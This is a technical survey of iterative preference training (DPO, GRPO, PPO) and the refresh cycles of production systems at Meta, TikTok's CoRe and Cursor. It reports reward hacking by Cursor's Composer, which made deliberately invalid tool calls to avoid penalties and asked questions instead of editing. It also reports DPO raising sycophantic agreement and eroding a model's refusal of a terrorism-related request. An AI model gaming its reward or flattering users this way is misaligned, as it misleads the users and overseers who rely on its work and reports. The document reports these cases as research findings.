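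Plotting the winner's and loser's implicit rewards separately makes the sign easy to see. *ACPO* (2026) did this for models that take images as well as text. Under DPO, the winner's implicit reward rose briefly and then dropped markedly after about 1,000 updates, and the loser's fell as well. The paper's remedy holds the winner's reward roughly steady, so that most of the change is in the loser's.

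This fall in probability is harmless if the probability moves to better answers, but it can also move to harmful ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes a case in which Gemma-2B-it refused to help a terrorist organisation infiltrate a government agency before DPO but complied afterwards, because training had moved probability away from refusals. Training in rounds offers some protection, because in the next round the oracle can judge the responses that gained probability.

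DPO also has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward comes from the same comparisons and can contain the same errors. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that PPO and DPO both amplified a bias that happened to accompany good answers, and that repeated rounds of retraining slowed this but also reduced quality somewhat. When the implicit reward is over-optimised, the gap between winners and losers keeps growing after quality on new prompts has stopped improving. With hard labels, only the learning rate and the number of updates limit this growth. The second round of REBEL may be a mild case of over-optimisation, as it reused the first round's prompts and lowered the ArenaHard score by four points.

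### Errors that pass from round to round

A judge's mistakes can accumulate over training rounds. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) analyses iterative DPO that samples many solutions to each problem and trains on one that a checker accepts. If the policy solves a hard problem 1% of the time, and the checker accepts all correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, two thirds of the accepted solutions are wrong. With 8 samples, the problem has about a 21% chance of entering the training set, and with 64 samples the chance is 86%. Sampling more therefore adds hard problems whose preferred solutions are mostly wrong, and the next round starts from a policy trained on them.

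Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested an extreme version where the label had nothing to do with quality. They gave models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, and ran DPO in rounds that always treated the latest model's response as the winner and the original model's as the loser. The trait usually grew when each round continued from the previous weights, in some runs until it could hardly get stronger. In one example, the average sentence was drastically shorter by the fourth round. The trait mostly did not grow when each round restarted from the original model. The one exception used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second round.

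Restarting also worked best in the most thorough study of over-optimisation in repeated RLHF, which used PPO. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human raters, and in each round they trained a much smaller reward model on fresh comparisons. In the first round, the true score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted each time kept a positive score even at high divergence.

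Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked clearly better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the old and new reward models gave little benefit, though it helped more when the reward model was larger. Gains shrank after the third round, and nothing the team tried eliminated over-optimisation completely.

Policies that continued from the previous round's weights did much worse. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. These were tiny models with a very weak KL penalty, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

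Ackermann and colleagues seem to contradict this. They kept the policy's weights, periodically reset GRPO's reference policy to the current one, and saw the win rate on Reddit summaries rise from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. Three of the four models they tried gained between 7.9 and 16.1 points, and the fourth did not improve. DPO with the same resets hardly changed, from 45.9% to 45.5% on the same Pythia model. In theory, several resets have the same optimum as one round with a weaker penalty, but in practice no single penalty strength matched GRPO with resets. They attribute the gain to training on past the point where the reward stops rising, because the gradients shrink and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses only after that point. The two studies agree if the result depends on whether the policy is sound or over-optimised at the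 end of a round, since the next round builds on its gains or faults.

Retraining the reward model does not always fix the problem either. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy's responses determine what the reward model is retrained on. If the policy concentrates on responses that the reward model overrates, the new comparisons are drawn from those responses, and retraining can reinforce the errors. In their small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. That fits Wolf and colleagues' results with larger reward models.

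The proposed remedy adjusts each response's score by an estimate of how much retraining would change it, so the policy gains less from scores that won't last. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a version that could consult the true judge while choosing responses won 63% of its comparisons with ordinary iterative training, excluding ties. The version developers could use in practice won 55% on the same measure, with nearly half of all comparisons tied. Both results compare one trained model with another, so they don't show that the ordinary run had collapsed.

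### Whether regression is the more stable choice

A regression loss removes some of these failures. DPO has no importance weights through which old samples could make its updates explode. It also doesn't use the sampler's probabilities, so a disagreement between the sampler and the trainer affects only which responses enter the data. OAPL does use those probabilities, but a disagreement has little effect on its updates. A token with a probability of 0.4 in the sampler and 0.01 in the trainer changes the response's log-ratio by 3.7, which shifts the fit by only 0.04 with the larger of the $\beta$ values that Ritter and colleagues tried in the loss. No loss removes the gap between the policy the trainer improves and the one the sampler runs.

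In both families, the policy can exploit a faulty judge, because this depends on the reward rather than on how the policy learns from it. Displacement also occurs in both. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) identifies a form of displacement as the main cause of GRPO's collapse in models that use search tools. In these runs, the reward often declines for a while before the run fails. PPO tended to be more stable in comparable settings, so stability also varies among policy-gradient methods.

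When regression runs in rounds, a wrong verdict stays in the data until the round ends, and the policy may train on it several times. Online training with the same judge would also repeat the judge's systematic errors, but new samples would replace the accidental ones. DPO's failures are also harder to notice because its loss doesn't measure absolute probability, and a developer who watches only the loss will miss them.

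The case for regression is therefore good when the main risks are old samples and mismatched software, but weak when the main risk is the judge. Even for old samples and mismatched software, the evidence is indirect. Ritter and colleagues kept OAPL stable on samples about 400 updates old, but they did not run GRPO on samples that old, and none of these studies compares DPO and GRPO under the same delays and mismatches.

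Reports of failed runs are also selective. Researchers who diagnose a collapse usually propose a remedy for it, which gives them a reason to pick settings where the collapse is dramatic. ByteDance's four failed runs can't be used to estimate how many similar runs succeed. Roe and colleagues, unusually, report their totals. When they trained models on their own documents instead of on preferences, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials. A paper that showed only those 12 would give a very different impression.

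Reporting only the best checkpoint of each run can also hide failures. Lei and colleagues report every score this way, so CISPO has a respectable 58.7 in their table although its training collapsed even on the freshest samples.

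## Reports from production: how often developers refresh their models and data

Companies that release models rarely compare refresh schedules under controlled conditions, and they choose what to publish. Their reports still show how often developers collect new data when they have to pay for labels and computation and face the consequences of a bad release.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) described a roughly weekly cycle in which Anthropic updated both the reward model and the policy with new human comparisons. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls this kind of repeated labelling effective but expensive and time-consuming.

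Meta kept training in rounds but used a regression loss. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each round trained the policy with DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, collected with the best models from earlier rounds. Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Meta still had to modify DPO, leaving formatting tokens out of the loss and taking steps to stop the preferred responses from becoming less likely.

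*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that PPO ran for about 28 hours on two servers and DPO for about 4 hours on one, so PPO took about fourteen times as much server time. PPO's average score was slightly lower, but the team had not tuned PPO and thought that tuning or more computation might raise its score. They chose DPO for preferences and kept PPO mainly for tasks where a program could check the answer.

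### Recent model reports

*Olmo 3* (2025), also from Ai2, still divides the work this way, with supervised fine-tuning first, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the supervised fine-tuned model.

Olmo 3's DPO stage is about as far from on-policy as preference training gets. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In another 125,000 pairs, a GPT judge chose between the responses. The contrast between the two responses matters more than the quality of the better one, since fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone lowered every score that *Olmo 3* reports for this test.

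As a side effect, the DPO stage also more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing to please the user), and the rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. In that last stage, the model learned from its own fresh responses, but these can correct a fault only if the reward penalises it.

Mistral samples new responses during preference training too. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes small models whose instruction-following versions are trained with supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO. A reward model estimates how likely each response in a pair is to be the better one, and the loss uses these probabilities instead of a hard label, much like DNO's soft targets. A response that loops endlessly automatically loses. Offline pairs may contain no such loops, which is one reason the Mistral team considers online sampling important.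 They report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than the offline version.

Mistral trains Ministral's reasoning models with both a policy gradient and a regression loss. It first uses GRPO, a policy gradient method, on mathematics, programming and visual problems, then on general prompts, where a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria. So Mistral no longer uses policy gradients only for checkable answers. For the final preference training, it still uses a regression loss, online DPO, to improve conversation.

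These reports show policy gradients becoming a standard stage of training alongside DPO, but they show no general move from DPO to policy gradients for training on preferences.

Even open recipes leave out details that matter for comparing methods. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) repeated the post-training of OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, with Ai2's own scripts. Ai2 had not published the logged settings of its reinforcement learning runs, and the learning rates in the experiment names ($7 \times 10^{-7}$ and $9 \times 10^{-7}$) differed from the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ in the published commands.

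### Meta's monthly cycle

Meta switched from online DPO to GRPO for one product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the underlying model. Eight came after the public launch in July 2024, about one a month. For each version, the team gathered new conversations and human comparisons, retrained the reward models and trained a new chat model. They then gave the new model to about 10% of users for a week while another 10% kept the current one.

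This arrangement allowed two controlled comparisons that academic studies cannot run. Each used the same starting model for both groups and measured the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them, if they used them at all).

In the first comparison, one group's model was trained with GRPO and the other's with online DPO, both using the same preference data. Breadth was 1.52% higher in the GRPO group. Nie and colleagues think this is because GRPO learns from the scores of all the sampled responses.

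The second comparison varied the age of the prompts. In a chat, the prompt contains the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies, so a prompt can be outdated even when the final response is new. Training on conversations with the latest model gave 1.6% more breadth and 10.6% more depth than training on conversations with earlier versions. Newer prompts increased breadth about as much as changing the loss did. The older conversations may also have differed in topic or available features, so the age of the model's replies may not explain the whole effect.

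Reward models also became outdated. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on batches of comparisons from four dates in 2024. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

| Newest batch in the reward model's training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
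| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Adding the new batch raised accuracy on that batch by 12 to 17 points each time. In a second set of comparisons, which annotators made while chatting with the characters, the September model scored 50% to 52% on every later batch, little better than guessing.

These figures strongly support regular labelling, but they don't show steady drift, because the September model did no worse on December's comparisons than on October's. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. Some of the gain from retraining may therefore come from learning the peculiarities of a batch.

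In one experiment, the team had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a single randomly chosen verdict for every pair. Both models were right about 71% of the time when tested on unanimous verdicts, but they were hardly distinguishable from an untrained baseline at 59% when tested on single verdicts. A developer can therefore save money by using one annotator per pair for training, but should pay for several when measuring progress.

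The results for the twelfth version show why Meta tested each model on users. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. In the user test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The new model also used far more emojis. Since then, the team has treated a reward model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

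Seven of the eight versions after launch increased engagement, but preference training does not account for all of the gains. The ninth version introduced images on request, which added 1.7% to breadth, and the tenth let the model send images unprompted. Engagement is also only a proxy for what is good for users.

### CoRe: weekly retraining

*CoRe* rewrites search queries on a short-video service. When someone types a vague query after watching a video, a 7-billion-parameter model uses the video to make the query more specific. The service's existing ranking model scores how relevant the rewritten query is to different videos, and the reward depends on how the scores for videos that users clicked compare with those for videos they ignored and for random videos.

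With this design, the TikTok team behind CoRe can score any number of rewrites without showing them to anyone. The policy writes 30 for each search, and training uses pairs made from the best two and the worst two. Initial training had four phases. In each phase, the policy wrote new rewrites for about 2.4 million searches, then trained on the pairs for one pass. The average reward rose from 1.14 after the first phase to 1.23 after the fourth. Since then, the team has trained a new version each week on that week's searches, starting from the version in use.

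The team rejected GRPO for three practical reasons:

- It would compute gradients for all 30 rewrites instead of at most four. With rewrites limited to 30 tokens, this step takes longer than generating the text.
- It would copy weights to the generating servers at every update. If each copy took two seconds and a week's training took 30,000 updates, copying alone would take about 17 hours.
- It would need rewards throughout training. In phases, the team can collect them at quiet times, when the ranking model is less busy serving users.

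The first reason concerns the choice of responses and doesn't depend on the loss, since a policy gradient can also train on only the best and worst samples, as the online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues does. The other two concern timing and would also apply to online DPO. The team adds that its loss was more stable over months of training than methods that update the policy from new samples at every step, but it gives no results for GRPO.

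It does report a failure of plain DPO, in which the average log-probability of the preferred rewrites fell from −20 to −100 over 10,000 updates. The team's mixed loss adds two smaller terms to DPO. One scores each rewrite separately as good or bad, and the other trains the model to imitate the preferred rewrites. With this loss, the log-probability rose to −10. The mixed loss also reached a slightly higher reward than DPO in an offline test, 1.93 against 1.89.

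Each weekly candidate has to pass an automatic check on searches from the following week. Three measures of reward must all improve, and four measures of the text, including its length, must stay within set limits. Over five months, 16 of 20 candidates passed. Three of the four failures had acceptable rewards but broke a limit on the text.

The limits on the text came from a problem in an earlier pilot. Rewrites grew longer as the policy learned to mention several possible meanings of a query, which the ranking model rewarded. Many rewrites hit the length limit, but the reward did not reflect this because it was based only on the part within the limit. When the team trained two otherwise identical candidates with and without a small penalty for length and truncation, the penalty cut the share of truncated rewrites from 82% to 38% and raised all three measures of reward.

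In trials with users, CoRe significantly reduced the number of searches people had to rephrase, though the team does not say by how much. The first trial compared CoRe with no rewriter, and the second tested using it at more stages of the search. Neither trial shows whether weekly retraining works better than monthly retraining, or whether training in phases works better than updating continually. To test the weekly schedule, the team would have to leave some users on an old version of the rewriter.

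### Cursor: several releases a day

The code editor company Cursor releases new models much more often. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they use a policy gradient to train it on users' reactions.

A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for a suggestion is

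$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of further edits elsewhere in the code.

Unlike CoRe, Tab has no separate model to score suggestions that users never saw, so Cursor has to release the latest policy to learn how people react to it. When the post appeared, releasing a new checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The post's title calls this "online RL", but each step starts only after Cursor has collected a large batch of reactions.

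The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, since $0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.01$. Most of the benefit came from showing users fewer suggestions they would have rejected. The post does not report how much of this improvement would have remained with daily or weekly releases.

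Cursor then applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the method can produce an improved checkpoint every five hours at its fastest. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs a set of tests before release. Feedback on a suggested edit usually arrives within an hour.

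In a trial with users, the method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the code and dissatisfied replies from users 3.13% less likely. Response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the post gives neither margins of error nor the number of checkpoints they are based on.

Training with real users did not prevent reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases. Frequent releases let developers correct a reward sooner, but they also bring any new reward hacking to users more quickly.

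Most of Composer's reinforcement learning still uses simulated programming tasks. Cursor credits the improvements in Composer 2.5, from May 2026, to larger-scale training, more complex simulated tasks and new learning methods, so this later progress is hard to attribute to any one method.

### The cost of each release

| | CharacterFlywheel | CoRe | Cursor Tab | Cursor Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
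| New version | About monthly | Weekly, if it passes | Every 1.5–2 hours | At most every 5 hours |
| Source of the reward | Reward models trained on annotators' choices | Ranking model and logged clicks | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Users' responses to edits |
| Check on a new version | Safety tests, offline tests and a week-long user trial | Seven automatic measures on newer searches | None described | Automatic tests |

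The theory of limited deployments counts the policies a developer releases, and at these services the burden of each release comes from testing it. Meta's week-long trial took up about a quarter of its monthly cycle. Composer could go through more than 30 checkpoints in a week, so a trial of that length could measure only their combined effect. Cursor instead relies on automatic tests for each checkpoint, which may miss a change that gradually annoys users.

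The right interval also depends on how quickly the task changes. The CoRe team chose weekly updates because it believes the way people phrase searches changes slowly. Its largest disturbance came when the company upgraded its own ranking model, which changed the reward. The reward measures jumped for one week, then returned to their usual range as new candidates trained on the new scores. Cursor updates quickly for a different reason. It wants its data to come from nearly the same policy it is training, because old samples are harder to learn from.

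### What asynchronous sampling can speed up

In the simplest form of online training, the trainer waits for every response in a batch to finish, and the generating servers then wait for the new weights. One long response can therefore hold up the whole system. In asynchronous training, the servers keep generating text while the trainer updates the policy on completed responses, so some samples come from slightly older weights.

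The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor keeps these samples fresh while training a model with about a trillion parameters. After every update, the trainer sends the servers only the changes in the weights. Even at one byte per parameter, a full copy would take about a terabyte, but the compressed changes take a few gigabytes. Servers can load them partway through a response, so later tokens can come from a newer policy than earlier ones. The transfer runs in the background without blocking training.

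With a system like this, copying weights is a much weaker reason to train in rounds. But faster transfer doesn't reduce the number of gradients CoRe computes or the load on its ranking model. Asynchronous training also needs careful engineering. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, so Cursor had to record which subnetworks the servers used for each token and make the trainer use nearly the same ones. A faster but less exact form of division in one number format made training diverge after about a hundred updates.

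None of this makes people judge responses faster. If annotators need a week to compare a new batch, an asynchronous system can generate fresh responses all week, but it must score them with a reward model trained only on older comparisons. Meta's September reward model shows how poorly such a model's scores may match the next batch of labels.

Cursor learns from what users do instead of paying annotators, but it still has to wait for users to respond. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours or less often. Feedback on a finished task should be clearer than feedback on a single edit, but with a new release every five hours, much of it would arrive after the model that did the work had been replaced.
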